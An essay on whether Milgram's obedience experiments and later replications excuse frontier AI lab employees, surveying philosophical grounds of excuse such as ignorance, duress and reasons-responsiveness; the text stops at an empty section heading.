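# From an hour in the laboratory to years on the payroll: do obedience experiments excuse frontier AI lab employees?

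## What Milgram's participants faced and how the result became an excuse for employees

The American social psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments on obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. A scientist ordered volunteers to give another person what looked like electric shocks, and Milgram recorded how far each volunteer went before refusing. In the first version he published, about two thirds never refused. In *Obedience to Authority*, his book on the whole series, Milgram (1974) concluded that "ordinary people, simply doing their jobs" can take part in terrible destruction without any hostility of their own.

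Many readers have also concluded that if most people would have obeyed, those who did obey deserve less blame. The same argument is made about employees, who also carry out tasks set by someone else. It is less clear whether it covers the staff of frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These employees can resign, and they have years to think about their work, whereas Milgram's volunteers had an hour.

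In moral philosophy, an excuse removes or reduces a person's blame for an act that is still wrong. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because somebody swapped the labels has an excuse. A justification shows that the act was not wrong. A nurse who cracks a patient's rib while restarting his heart has done nothing wrong. Mitigation is a partial excuse, which the nurse might offer if she misread a label at the end of a double shift. Milgram's results bear on excuse and mitigation rather than justification, since hardly anyone thinks that the shocks were right because most people gave them.

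### The baseline experiment

For most participants, the baseline experiment, Milgram's first published obedience study, began with a newspaper advertisement. According to Outlook India's *The Origins Of Evil*, a New Haven paper ran it on 18 June 1961, asking for 500 men to help with a "scientific study of memory and learning" and offering $4.00 for an hour of their time. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram counted 296 replies for the whole series, which was too few, so he also wrote to several thousand residents listed in the telephone directory. The baseline experiment had 40 participants, all men between 20 and 50, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers.

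In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that each man was met at the laboratory by a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant of 47, who posed as a second volunteer but worked for Milgram. The experimenter said the study was about how punishment affects learning, and the two men drew slips of paper to decide who would be teacher and who would be learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the real participant always got that role. He then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and fix an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

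The participant sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels under the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. To make the machine convincing, the experimenter gave the participant a real 45-volt shock on the wrist. The participant then had to read out word pairs and test the learner's memory of them. After every wrong answer, the participant had to announce the voltage and press the switch, moving one switch higher with each mistake. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for each right one.

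For the first 19 switches the participant heard no complaint. (The screams and pleas that many people associate with Milgram belong to later versions.) At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Participants usually turned to the experimenter at this point, and he told them to wait five to ten seconds, count silence as a wrong answer and carry on. The learner pounded again after 315 volts, then was silent for the remaining nine switches.

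When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, always in the same order:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. The fourth prod was therefore false, and the experimenter had no way to enforce it. He had already said the participant could keep the money whatever happened, and nobody threatened a penalty for leaving.

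Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict how 100 people would behave in this set-up. On average they expected 1.2 to reach the last switch, and the most pessimistic student expected three. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men gave every shock they were told to give, and the other 14 stopped at various points from 300 volts upward. Few stayed calm, and men sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, one so violent that Milgram halted the session. When asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, participants gave an average rating of 13.42 out of 14.

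This distress complicates the question of blame. It makes it hard to believe that the men were sadists, but it also suggests that many of them recognised, while pressing the switches, that something was badly wrong.

Researchers dispute how far the finding holds up. Milgram reported somewhat higher obedience when the experiment was repeated in other places, including Princeton, Munich and Australia. Nobody can repeat the original procedure today, and FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* instead cites partial replications such as Jerry Burger's in 2009. Some critics doubt that all participants believed the shocks were real. In *Milgram revisited*, Smeulers (2020) examined whether the experiments can still explain mass atrocities now that Milgram's archives are open.

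### From explanation to excuse

Milgram himself took a first step towards the excuse. He wrote that judging the obedient from an armchair is "hardly a fair standard", and that it would be a mistake to treat the Nuremberg defendants' plea that they had only done their duty as a "thin alibi". In *The Obedience Alibi*, the psychologist David Mandel (1998) accused Milgram of giving the perpetrators of the Holocaust a scientific defence without ever making a scholarly comparison between his experiments and their crimes.

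A narrower reading of Milgram is possible, and probably fairer. His remark about the alibi concerns sincerity: people in subordinate positions really do come to think of themselves as not responsible. They can think so and be mistaken. In the same chapter Milgram was hard on participants who disapproved inwardly and kept pressing the switches, since private feelings count for little morally until somebody acts on them. The full excuse is an argument from analogy that goes some way beyond him:

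1. In the baseline experiment, most ordinary people obeyed orders to do something seriously wrong.
2. So the situation, and not some rare wickedness, explains much of what they did.
3. So they deserve less blame than their acts would otherwise earn them.
4. Employees who work under an employer's authority are in a relevantly similar situation.
5. So employees deserve less blame, too, for the wrong they help to do.

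The step from 1 to 2 has good support. *The Perils of Obedience* describes a later version in which 40 participants chose the shock level themselves. Without orders, most of the cruelty disappeared, and 38 of the 40 never went past 150 volts, the point of the learner's first loud protest.

But "much" in premise 2 does not mean "all", as two participants in Milgram's article illustrate. Both took part in versions in which the learner complained of his heart. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, stopped at 210 volts. When the experimenter told her she had no other choice, she replied that she and the learner were there of their own free will. Fred Prozi, an unemployed man of about fifty, protested that he was not going to kill the man next door and asked who would take responsibility. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi went on to 450 volts. The same script produced both outcomes, so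 something about the two people must also be part of the explanation.

It also matters why participants obeyed. Milgram's explanation was the "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of somebody else's wishes and hands over responsibility along with control. Mandel found a problem for this in Milgram's own figures. When participants divided up the responsibility for the shocks, obedient and defiant ones assigned almost the same share to the experimenter (38.4 and 38.8 percent), but obedient ones assigned more to the victim (25.3 percent against 12.8). By subtraction, obedient participants took less responsibility themselves (about 36 percent against 48) and shifted the difference to the victim, which is a poor basis for an excuse.

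The psychologist Alexander Haslam and his colleagues proposed a different explanation after analysing what participants had written about the experiment. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, they concluded that the participants were "engaged followers" who believed in the science and thought they were doing right. If so, an excuse would have to rest on a mistaken belief rather than on pressure that people could not withstand. But before the participants wrote their comments, Milgram had sent them a letter saying how valuable the research was, which may explain some of their enthusiasm.

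The step from 2 to 3 raises most of the philosophical problems, because every act has some explanation but not every explanation excuses. James Waller, a genocide scholar who has spent much of his career explaining how ordinary people come to kill, makes the same point in a line quoted by Bowen: "To understand all is not to forgive all." The argument therefore needs a further principle about which features of a situation reduce blame, and theories of excuse differ on what that principle is.

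### The employees and what they might need an excuse for

Premise 4 would not have surprised Milgram, who wrote that authority makes behaviour legitimate in the same way for a "soldier, employee, or executioner at the state prison". One of his variations resembles office work much more than the baseline experiment does. In it, the participant only read out the word test while somebody else pressed the switch. Thirty-seven of 40 stayed to the end, and they said afterwards that the responsibility belonged to the man at the switch. Milgram thought this version was more typical of modern society, where a person is often "only an intermediate link in a chain" and never sees the final result. In his epilogue he added that obedience outside the laboratory seldom looks like a clash of wills, and that it usually happens in a setting dominated by careers, technical routine and good relations with colleagues.

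A frontier lab fits that description fairly well. Its employees include researchers who design training methods, engineers who keep the computing clusters running, testers who look for dangerous abilities in new models, security staff, lawyers, salespeople and recruiters. None of them alone makes a model or decides what happens to it. They also differ a lot in what they know and can influence, so an excuse that suits a recruiter may not suit the head of a research team.

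People disagree about whether lab employees need an excuse. Critics say they are helping to build systems that could make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, put large numbers of people out of work, or escape human control, and that competition between the labs leaves too little time to prevent any of this. Defenders reply that the same systems promise large gains in medicine and science, and that it is better to have careful people at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. If the defenders are right, the employees have a justification and don't need an excuse. The analogy with Milgram matters only if some of the work is wrong, though not necessarily all of it. For example, helping to release a model after testers have reported serious faults in it could be wrong even if building the model was not.

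### One hour against years

Scholars first fought over premise 4 in connection with the Holocaust, which Milgram had brought up in the opening paragraph of his 1963 paper. Russell (2019), in *Understanding Willing Participants, Volume 2*, noted that a growing number of them reject the parallel. Waller (2007), in *Becoming Evil*, gave four contrasts:

- The experimenter assured participants that the shocks would do no permanent damage, while the perpetrators of the Holocaust knew that they were killing and maiming.
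- Participants did not know the learner and had no prejudice against him, while the perpetrators had learned over a lifetime to despise their victims.
- Participants were often in anguish over what they did, while the people who designed and carried out the genocide were pursuing a goal that they had set beforehand.
- The experiment lasted an hour and left no time to think about what one was doing, while the Holocaust went on for years, with ample time for moral assessment.

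We can learn from this list without likening AI researchers to mass murderers. The contrasts about hatred and purpose don't apply to lab employees, who do not despise the people their work might harm and in that respect are closer to Milgram's participants than the perpetrators were. That leaves the contrasts about knowledge and time. The one about time is, if anything, sharper than Waller made it, because Mandel estimates that participants spent no more than half an hour in the situation, under constant pressure and probably without enough time to see it differently.

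Milgram had answered this kind of objection decades earlier. He argued that whether the result generalizes depends on whether the same essential process is present, not on outward differences. A burning match and a forest fire are both combustion, despite their enormous difference in size. In obedience, the essential process is present whenever a person accepts that somebody else's status gives them the right to tell him what to do. Milgram himself raised the difference in time, an hour against more than a decade, and did not think it invalidated the comparison.

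This is a reasonable reply as a point about psychology, but it depends on having the right account of the process. Mandel doubted that Milgram's account was right, because it is circular: it explains obedience by an agentic state, and the agentic state by a readiness to obey. He also objected that orders in Milgram's model flow only downwards, with no room for subordinates who influence their superiors or start things themselves. That objection has some force for a frontier lab, where a researcher may well have proposed the project she is working on.

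Even if the reply is right about the psychology, it falls short as a point about blame. A match and a forest fire may be the same chemical process, but a match is much easier to put out. Two people can likewise feel the same pull of authority while one has far more opportunity to resist it, and blame usually depends on that opportunity. Milgram hardly claimed otherwise, since he wrote in his preface that he wanted to understand obedience and not to judge it morally.

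Milgram guessed that long exposure makes authority stronger, because people come to internalise it in a way they could not during an hour in the laboratory. Waller treated years on the job as a chance to reflect. Both could be right, in which case the difference in duration would weaken the excuse by giving employees time to reflect, but also support it by strengthening the authority they are under.

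A job at a frontier lab differs from an evening at Yale in more than length. Milgram's participant was a novice with nobody to talk to and only the experimenter's word about the shocks. Many lab employees are experts who can read the evidence on risk for themselves, and they have colleagues, some of whom object and some of whom reassure. The participant risked only embarrassment by walking out, while an employee who resigns may lose income, standing and whatever influence she had inside the lab. His victim was a particular man pounding on a wall, but the harms that critics of the labs fear are mostly uncertain and in the future, with no identified victims yet. He also went home the same evening much as he had come, whereas years of employment can change what a person believes, whom she trusts and what she is still able to notice.

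## Which features of a situation can excuse

Almost everything about a job at a frontier lab differs from an evening in Milgram's laboratory, so a long list of differences proves little. Lab employees earn far more than $4.00 an hour, and no stern experimenter in a grey coat stands behind them, but neither fact obviously changes how much blame they deserve. To tell which differences matter, we need to know what the excuse for Milgram's subjects was based on.

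### A test of relevance

Philosophers have had a similar argument about soldiers. In *From My Lai to Abu Ghraib*, John Doris and Dominic Murphy claimed that the pressures of war excuse much wartime wrongdoing. These pressures include noise, filth, exhaustion, the loss of comrades, and training that rewards obedience and demonises the enemy. David Brink (2013), in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, accepted that they can fully or partly excuse a soldier who makes a terrible mistake in battle. But Doris and Murphy also applied the excuse to My Lai, where American soldiers killed at least 400 unarmed people in 1968, and to the guards who tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Brink objected that most of what made the excuse plausible in battle, above all the need to decide in an instant, was weak or missing in these cases, so the excuse was weaker too.

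By the same reasoning, a difference between Milgram's experiment and a job at an AI lab weakens the employees' excuse only if the participants' excuse rested on the feature that differs. Suppose the experimenter's false assurance about the shocks excused the participants. Then the employees' years on the job matter only if the extra time lets them find out the truth. If haste excused the participants, the extra time matters directly, and how much employees know matters less.

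This test alone doesn't settle whether employees are excused. A job may lack the feature that excused the participants but have a different one that excuses employees. The test also assumes that the participants had an excuse. If they didn't, the analogy can't excuse employees, who would need a separate excuse.

### Why the obedience rate excuses nobody

A high rate of obedience does not by itself excuse the people who obey. Suppose the head of an estate agency tells 40 agents not to mention to buyers that a cellar floods, and 38 keep quiet, mostly because the commission is good and speaking up would be awkward. That rate is much higher than the 26 out of 40 in the baseline experiment, but it excuses none of them, because they knew about the water and could have mentioned it with little sacrifice. If the rate itself excused them, each of the 38 would become more blameworthy whenever a few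 colleagues decided to speak up, even though his own choice had not changed.

When nearly everybody fails at something, the high failure rate can still be evidence that it is very hard. But people may also fail because failing is convenient, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. In *Situationism, capacities and culpability*, Piovarchy (2022) criticises using base rates of wrongdoing to judge what people were capable of, though he largely excuses many participants in experiments of this kind.

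The obedience rate may matter more for the separate question of who is entitled to blame the participants. In *Situationism, subjunctive hypocrisy and standing to blame*, Piovarchy argues that since most of us would have done what Milgram's obedient participants did, at least 80 percent of us lack the standing to blame them. That could be true even if they were fully to blame, just as a smoker can be right about the harms of smoking and still be the wrong person to lecture another smoker about them.

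So the excuse needs some other ground. Five are worth considering: impaired responsiveness to reasons, lack of fair opportunity, duress, blameless ignorance, and the absence of ill will or disregard. They overlap, and a person may be able to appeal to several.

### Impaired reasons-responsiveness

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act on them. In *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, Nelkin (2011) holds that a person is responsible for an action if and only if she acts with the ability to recognise and act for good reasons. A situation that takes this ability away would therefore excuse what she does while she lacks it.

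*Responsibility and Situationism* (Warmke 2022) describes two ways the situation could have kept Milgram's participants from stopping. A man may have known that the learner was in pain without registering it as a reason to stop. Or he may have seen that he should stop but been unable to act on it. Fred Prozi, who protested and still went on to 450 volts, could be an example of the second. Warmke quotes Nelkin (2005), who worried that participants in such experiments seem to act for bad reasons, or at least not for good ones, and that "they seem stuck doing so".

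Features of Milgram's set-up would support an excuse of this kind if they made it hard for participants to think or to act on their thoughts. *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations* (Piovarchy 2023) lists stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity as conditions that can temporarily compromise the capacity to respond to moral reasons. Milgram's participants faced all three. They were distressed, the machine was new to them, and the scientist's calm was hard to reconcile with the pounding on the wall.

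Brink disagrees. He argues that the experiments measure performance, not competence, and that people constantly fail to use capacities they have. A golfer misses a putt he could have made, and a dieter eats a dessert he could have refused. If failing to use a capacity were enough for an excuse, every wrong would be excused.

Brink judges whether someone had the capacity by asking what that person would have done in slightly different circumstances. Since this can't be observed directly, he looks at how other people behaved in Milgram's variations. When participants had to put the learner's hand on the shock plate themselves, only 30 percent went to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions remotely, about 20 percent did. Brink reasons that if most people stop once the set-up changes a little, then most people are able to stop. He also takes the participants' distress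 as a sign that they had the capacity.

This is a good argument, but the same figures can support the other side. Piovarchy proposes in *Situationism, capacities and culpability* that a factor impeded people's capacities when this best explains a change in their pattern of responses. Moving the experimenter out of the room cut full obedience by more than two thirds, and one explanation is that his presence made people less able to refuse. Sartorio, in *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, also sees a problem with defences of responsibility that rely on what people would do in other scenarios. As Warmke reports it, she worries that some aspect of the actual situation can "grip" us. Even if a man would have refused once the grip loosened, he may not have been able to loosen it himself.

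Both sides accept that the fall in obedience shows the situation mattered. It doesn't show whether the situation made refusal impossible, hard or merely unattractive. "Hard" seems most likely, at least for many of the men. Fourteen of the 40 stopped under the same script, so refusal wasn't impossible for people in general, and the distress of the others suggests that they didn't continue merely because it was convenient. Since the capacity to respond to reasons comes in degrees, the difficulty of refusing supports mitigation better than a full excuse.

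Warmke concludes that the research is unflattering but does not show that situations generally undermine this capacity. Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, takes the threat more seriously. He thinks theories based on responsiveness to reasons can largely meet it, but only by giving up some familiar assumptions about responsible agency.

An employee cannot claim that pressure left her unable to respond to moral reasons if she still responds to them under much the same pressure. An engineer who refuses when her manager asks her to fake an expenses claim has shown that she can refuse him. She would need to explain why she could not refuse when he asked her to drop a safety test.

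### Fair opportunity and duress

Fair opportunity is a reasonable chance to avoid wrongdoing, given one's abilities and circumstances. Brink divides it into normative competence, his name for reasons-responsiveness, and situational control, which coercion and similar pressures take away. A fully normatively competent person can still lack a fair opportunity if every alternative is terrible or the chance to act passes before anyone could reasonably take it.

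A reasonable alternative defeats an excuse if the person knew or should have known about it, but it has to be reasonable for her and not just possible in theory. Participants in the obedience experiments could leave and keep the money, so it seems fair to say they had a real opportunity to stop, though it was awkward to use. The best argument for excusing them is that their chances to stop came quickly and under supervision, with nobody to consult and an experimenter who had a reply ready for each objection.

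Duress is pressure from a threat so serious that a person cannot fairly be expected to resist it. The standard example is someone who drives a getaway car because the robbers have threatened his family. Brink cites the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states, under which the test is whether a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist the threat.

The baseline experiment involved nothing close to duress. Brink and Warmke both point out that no reasonable account of coercion covers the experimenter's requests. Brink adds that participants wouldn't be excused even if duress included hard choices that no other person imposed, like that of Aristotle's sea captain, who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm. The choice between pressing a switch and disappointing a scientist is not hard enough. A participant who believed the fourth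 prod, that he had no other choice, might have felt trapped, but no one had threatened him.

The participants never had an excuse of duress, so by the relevance test, employees' freedom to resign cannot weaken it. If anything, employees are a little closer to duress than the participants were, because they may lose their income if they leave, but they are much further from it than the man in the getaway car. Duress does not excuse someone if the threat is empty or if a reasonably firm person would resist it.

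### Blameless ignorance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion. Although she caused it, she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. Her capacities were intact and nobody had threatened her, but she lacked a fact that would have given her a reason to leave the switch alone.

Warmke uses a similar case to distinguish ignorance from impaired capacities. If a large metal shield hides an injured man from a passer-by, she has an excuse for not helping, even though her ability to respond to reasons is unimpaired.

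In the baseline experiment, the experimenter assured participants that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. A participant who believed him had some excuse for risking such an injury. But the assurance did not cover pain, and the participants' own ratings show that they thought the shocks hurt badly. Ignorance can therefore reduce their blame for risking the learner's life, but hardly for causing him pain.

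This excuse fails if the person knew the relevant facts, or if her ignorance was culpable, meaning that she can be blamed for it. For example, someone who throws away a warning letter unopened is to blame for not knowing what it said. Philosophers disagree about whether an honest moral mistake excuses in the way that a factual one does. If Haslam and his colleagues are right about "engaged followers", some participants may have made a moral mistake, knowing all the relevant facts but weighing them badly.

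### Ill will and disregard

If a stranger treads on your foot by accident, you have little reason to blame him unless he was careless. On one view, this is because blame is a response to the attitudes people express in their actions, so an act that expresses neither ill will nor disregard for others gives no grounds for blame.

Milgram's participants had no grudge against the learner, and many were visibly distressed. On this view, both facts seem to favour an excuse, but they don't establish one, because people can disregard others without being hostile to them. A driver who reads messages at the wheel wishes nobody harm but still gives too little weight to other people's safety. A participant who thinks that a man is in extreme pain and presses the next switch to avoid a scene is arguably making the same mistake, even if his trembling shows that he cares to some extent.

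This view can also take an excuse away. *War Crimes*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a book by Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, quotes them as holding that blame doesn't depend on whether people controlled how their attitudes formed. They concede that situational pressure may make it unreasonable to expect soldiers to see that their acts are wrong, but think it is still reasonable to blame them. Talbert had already argued in *Situationism, normative competence, and responsibility for wartime behavior* (2009) that soldiers can be responsible even when their moral capacities are substantially impaired. The reviewer replies that the question at issue is whether such soldiers have enough moral agency to be culpable.

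The reply is fair as a challenge, since it is odd to say that a man's act expresses contempt for a reason he could not see. But if Talbert and Wolfendale are right, a lab employee who has stopped taking warnings seriously cannot excuse herself by explaining how working there made her that way.

### When an earlier choice brings the blame back

Sometimes a person has an excuse for what she does now but is to blame for needing it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he chose to drink with the car keys in his pocket. Philosophers call it tracing when we blame someone for a present failure because of an earlier choice that led to it. The Model Penal Code similarly denies the defence of duress to people who are responsible for being under it. Tracing can also apply to someone who is ignorant because she decided not to look.

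The main difficulty is that the earlier choice may have been innocent. Milgram's participants volunteered for a study of memory, and nothing in the invitation suggested that a scientist would tell them to hurt someone. If the situation later impaired their judgment, their failure can't be traced to an earlier fault.

An engineer may have joined a lab to work on translation software, years before it built anything that worried her. If she could not reasonably have foreseen where the job would lead, joining was innocent too. Somebody who joined last year, after reading the public warnings, could have foreseen more, though she may have joined to make the systems safer.

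A critic can instead point to a later choice, such as accepting a promotion or deciding to stop reading incident reports. This works if the employee could still judge well at that point and had some idea of what would follow, but less well if her judgment changed gradually, through steps that each looked reasonable at the time.

### Deferring to a usually reliable authority

Alan Strudler and Danielle Warren tried to build an excuse that would reach from the laboratory to the office. Strudler and Warren (2001), in *Authority, heuristics, and the structure of excuses*, start from heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually give good results for little effort. Deferring to authority is one of them, and they extend their assessment of Milgram's participants to managers who respond to authority inside complex organisations. An excuse of this kind can be put in four steps:

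1. Nobody can check every instruction, and the people who give instructions often know more about the matter.
2. So deferring to them usually works better than second-guessing them.
3. A person who follows a generally sensible rule need not be careless when it fails on a particular occasion.
4. So she deserves less blame for the resulting harm than somebody who had no good reason to defer.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anybody to be helpless. It rests on blameless ignorance and the absence of disregard, and it fits much of ordinary office life, where a manager who relies on the legal department is usually doing her job properly.

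But an authority can be reliable about one thing and not another. A scientist at Yale is a good source on whether a shock damages tissue, but he has no special expertise on whether a volunteer may go on hurting a man who has stopped answering. The rule also has exceptions that most people know. *Obedience and control* (Brigaglia, 2026) describes an ideal in which subordinates carry out normal orders promptly but suspend and examine suspicious ones. The man's pounding on the wall is a fairly clear reason for suspicion.

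If a person has time to check what she is told, whether she has an excuse depends on how she uses that time. Suppose the head of testing at a frontier lab tells an engineer that a new model has passed its safety tests and asks her to prepare the release. If the release is in an hour and nothing looks wrong, she has a good excuse for trusting him. But suppose the test report has been available for six weeks and a colleague has told her that the model failed two of the tests. If she still doesn't open the report, she can no longer excuse herself by saying she trusted him, because she had both a reason to doubt him and the means to check.

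She might also read the report, find that part of it is outside her field, ask about the two tests and get plausible answers. She is still deferring, but now she has a better excuse. Years in the same organisation can have a similar effect, because she sees how often the head of testing turns out to be right. The more his past assurances have held up, the more reasonable it is to trust the next one. But she could never check everything her colleagues do, however long she stayed, so time removes this excuse mainly from people who ignored a warning.

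Other features of the job also bear on some grounds of excuse and hardly touch others:

| Ground of excuse | Time | Knowledge | Peers | Exit | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired reasons-responsiveness | Weakens it if haste caused the impairment | Helps if it reduces confusion | May clear or cloud judgment | Little direct effect | A visible victim makes the reason to stop harder to miss |
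| Lack of fair opportunity | Gives more chances to stop | Reveals the alternatives | May make refusal easier or harder | Weakens it if leaving is affordable | Signals when to stop |
| Duress | Helps only if it allows an escape from the threat | May expose an empty threat | May share the cost or add to the pressure | Central: what does leaving cost? | Little direct effect |
| Blameless ignorance | Weakens it if checking was possible | Defeats it directly | May inform or mislead | Little direct effect | Makes ignorance harder to claim |
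| No ill will or disregard | Long participation may suggest disregard | Makes indifference harder to deny | Little direct effect | Staying may reflect care or self-interest | Ignoring a visible victim suggests disregard |

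## Time to think and repeated chances to refuse

An engineer who has spent four years at a frontier lab has worked about 900 days. Mandel estimates that Milgram's participants were under pressure for half an hour at most. The extra time could count against her because she has longer to think before she does what her manager wants and more chances to refuse. People can have one of these without the other. A nightclub doorman decides whom to let in hundreds of times a week, with a few seconds for each person, while a juror may have days to reach a single verdict.

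### How the task kept participants busy

Jerry Burger, who ran the 2009 partial replication, only realised how demanding the participant's job was when he began rehearsing it. *Alive and well after all these years* (Burger, 2011) lists the steps for each question. The participant found the right test item, read it out, noted the learner's answer and worked out whether it was correct. If it was wrong, the participant told the learner so, gave the right answer, found the next switch, announced the voltage and pressed the switch. The experimenter had asked the participant at the start to keep up "a brisk pace", and if the participant paused, the experimenter prodded him or told him what came next.

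Milgram had found in pretests that people needed practice with the procedure, so each man began with a trial list of ten words. The learner got seven wrong, which meant the man had already given seven shocks, the last at 105 volts, before the real run began. With 30 switches and about three wrong answers for each right one, a full real run took some 40 questions. If it lasted half an hour, each question took 45 seconds, and reading, checking and announcing must have filled much of that time.

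The clearest gaps were the waits of five to ten seconds after the learner, who had been pounding on the wall, stopped answering. A man who went to 450 volts sat through ten of them, a total of 50 to 100 seconds with nothing to do except listen for the learner.

Refusing also took persistence. A participant had to hold out through all four prods, and the experimenter went back to the first one each time he balked at a later switch. Someone who objected at 300 volts and gave in after the third prod would face all four again if he objected at 315. He didn't know that refusing twice more at 300 volts would have ended the session, and in the fourth prod the experimenter would have told him he had no choice but to go on. So although a participant could have stopped at any of the 30 switches, it's a little unfair to say he ignored 30 easy chances to leave.

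### Burger's guess about a pause

Burger names four features that made it hard for participants to disobey. The shocks rose in small steps, responsibility was easy to pass on to someone else, the situation was new to them, and they had little time to think.

A job at a frontier lab removes at most two of these. The employee has more time, and her work stops being new to her, though experience may not help her see the risks. The small steps remain. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, an employee who accepted the risks of the previous release has to accept only slightly more for the next. Responsibility is also easier to pass on in a company of thousands than in a laboratory of three.

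This second point matters because feeling responsible was correlated with refusing. When Burger and his colleagues coded what people said during his replication, they found that 66.7 percent of those who stopped early had said something that showed they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12.2 percent of those who followed the instructions to the end. This doesn't show that the feeling made people stop, since someone who has already decided to stop may mention responsibility to explain himself. But if it did, extra time would help an employee only to the extent that she spent it thinking about her own responsibility.

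Burger asks what would have happened if the experimenter had given participants a few minutes to decide after the learner's first protest. He thinks significantly fewer would have continued, but acknowledges that this is a guess. His evidence is indirect. Other researchers found that people with a distracting task are worse at judging arguments and at explaining why others behave as they do. Distracted people tend to go by whatever is most obvious, which in Milgram's laboratory was an expert saying that everything was fine.

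*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), an analysis of Milgram's own conditions, can't confirm or refute the guess. It identified eight factors that affected whether participants went to 450 volts, including how directive the experimenter was and how close he stood. (This is a different Haslam from the one who described "engaged followers".) Time to think isn't among the eight, but the analysis could only detect the effects of factors Milgram varied.

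Even with a pause, some participants might not have stopped. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, quotes Milgram's later remark that many participants felt they ought not to go on but were "unable to translate this conviction into action". Fred Prozi, who protested but carried on, had already noticed the problem. A pause would have helped him only if it made it easier to act on what he already thought, perhaps by letting him leave the room and decide to stop before he came back.

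### Students with three minutes alone

One later experiment did give people time to themselves. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, recruited 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome that had kept six people in complete isolation. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had carried on after two of the six asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and needed each participant to write a message persuading the students they had named to take part.

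The experimenter then left the room for three minutes so that the student could reflect. When he came back, he took the student to a computer in a second room and explained that the message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the negative effects. Then he left again for seven minutes. The room also contained a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a university research committee.

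Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5 percent) wrote the message and did not report the study. Another 21 (14.1 percent) refused, and 14 (9.4 percent) reported the study. Nine of those 14 had written the message first, so 123 students (83 percent) wrote it in all. When Bocchiaro and his colleagues described the same situation to 138 other students, only 3.6 percent expected to obey.

This result seems to count against Burger's guess. Most students obeyed even though they had three minutes to think and another seven without supervision, could refuse with a single "no", and weren't drawn in by a series of small steps. But every student got the same three minutes, so without a hurried group for comparison, we can't know whether the pause did nothing or brought obedience down from 95 percent. The request was also milder than Milgram's. Nobody was in pain yet, and the committee might still have stopped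 the study, so a student could write the message and hope it would never matter.

The experimenter noticed that students who refused had mostly made up their minds in the first room, where they had been left to reflect, so the three minutes may have helped a minority. But one obedient student explained afterwards, "It was expected of me, that's why I continued." Someone who thinks that settles the matter might not ask whether the request is right, even with three years to think about it instead of three minutes.

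### Advance warning and legal responsibility

The Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers designed an experiment in Utrecht that looks more like office work. *Administrative Obedience* (Meeus and Raaijmakers, 1986) describes a version in which participants gave a test to an actor posing as a job applicant, who would supposedly get the job only if he passed. The experimenter ordered them to unsettle him as part of a research project on stress. *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm* (Navarick, 2012) adds that there were 15 scripted remarks disparaging the applicant's answers, and that from the eighth onward he asked the participant to stop, with growing distress. If the participant kept going, the applicant appeared to fail the test and stay unemployed.

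With the experimenter in the room, 91.7 percent of participants made all 15 remarks, although they thought the orders were unfair and disliked following them. In *The Obedience Experiments*, Gibson (2019) reports 83 and 91 percent for two baseline versions and describes two variations that directly concern time.

In one variation, participants knew beforehand what the experiment would involve, and they obeyed no less. Of these results, this one is closest to an employee's situation, because she also knows roughly what next quarter's work will be and can think about it before she arrives. It isn't conclusive, because participants may not have used the warning to think, and if some of those who objected stayed at home, the people who turned up would have been more willing than average.

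In the other variation, the experimenter told participants that they were legally responsible for what they did, and obedience fell. They had no more time than before, but they now had a reason to consider what would happen to them. The drop suggests that at least some of the people who obeyed in the baseline versions could have refused, since they would presumably have done so if their own interests had been at stake. Brink judges capacity by what people do when circumstances change slightly, and by that standard the result counts against saying that they lacked the capacity to refuse.

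Researchers at the University of Regensburg (2023) found a related effect with a less serious task. They asked people to destroy various objects in a coffee grinder, including what appeared to be live bugs. More people were willing to kill the bugs under orders than when the researchers kept reminding them that the decision was theirs. People seem more likely to refuse when somebody points out that they can. An employee at a release meeting where the only agenda item is the schedule can object, but nobody has asked her whether the release should go ahead.

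In Utrecht, the share of participants who made all the remarks also fell from 91.7 to 36.4 percent when the experimenter left, much like the fall in Milgram's own version with an absent experimenter. A critic of lab employees can argue from this that an engineer has every evening and weekend to reconsider without a manager prodding her. The Amsterdam study weakens that argument, because its experimenter also left and most of the students still complied. This may be because the applicant in Utrecht was audibly upset, while the people at risk in Amsterdam were somewhere else and knew nothing about it.

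### Why most refusals came early

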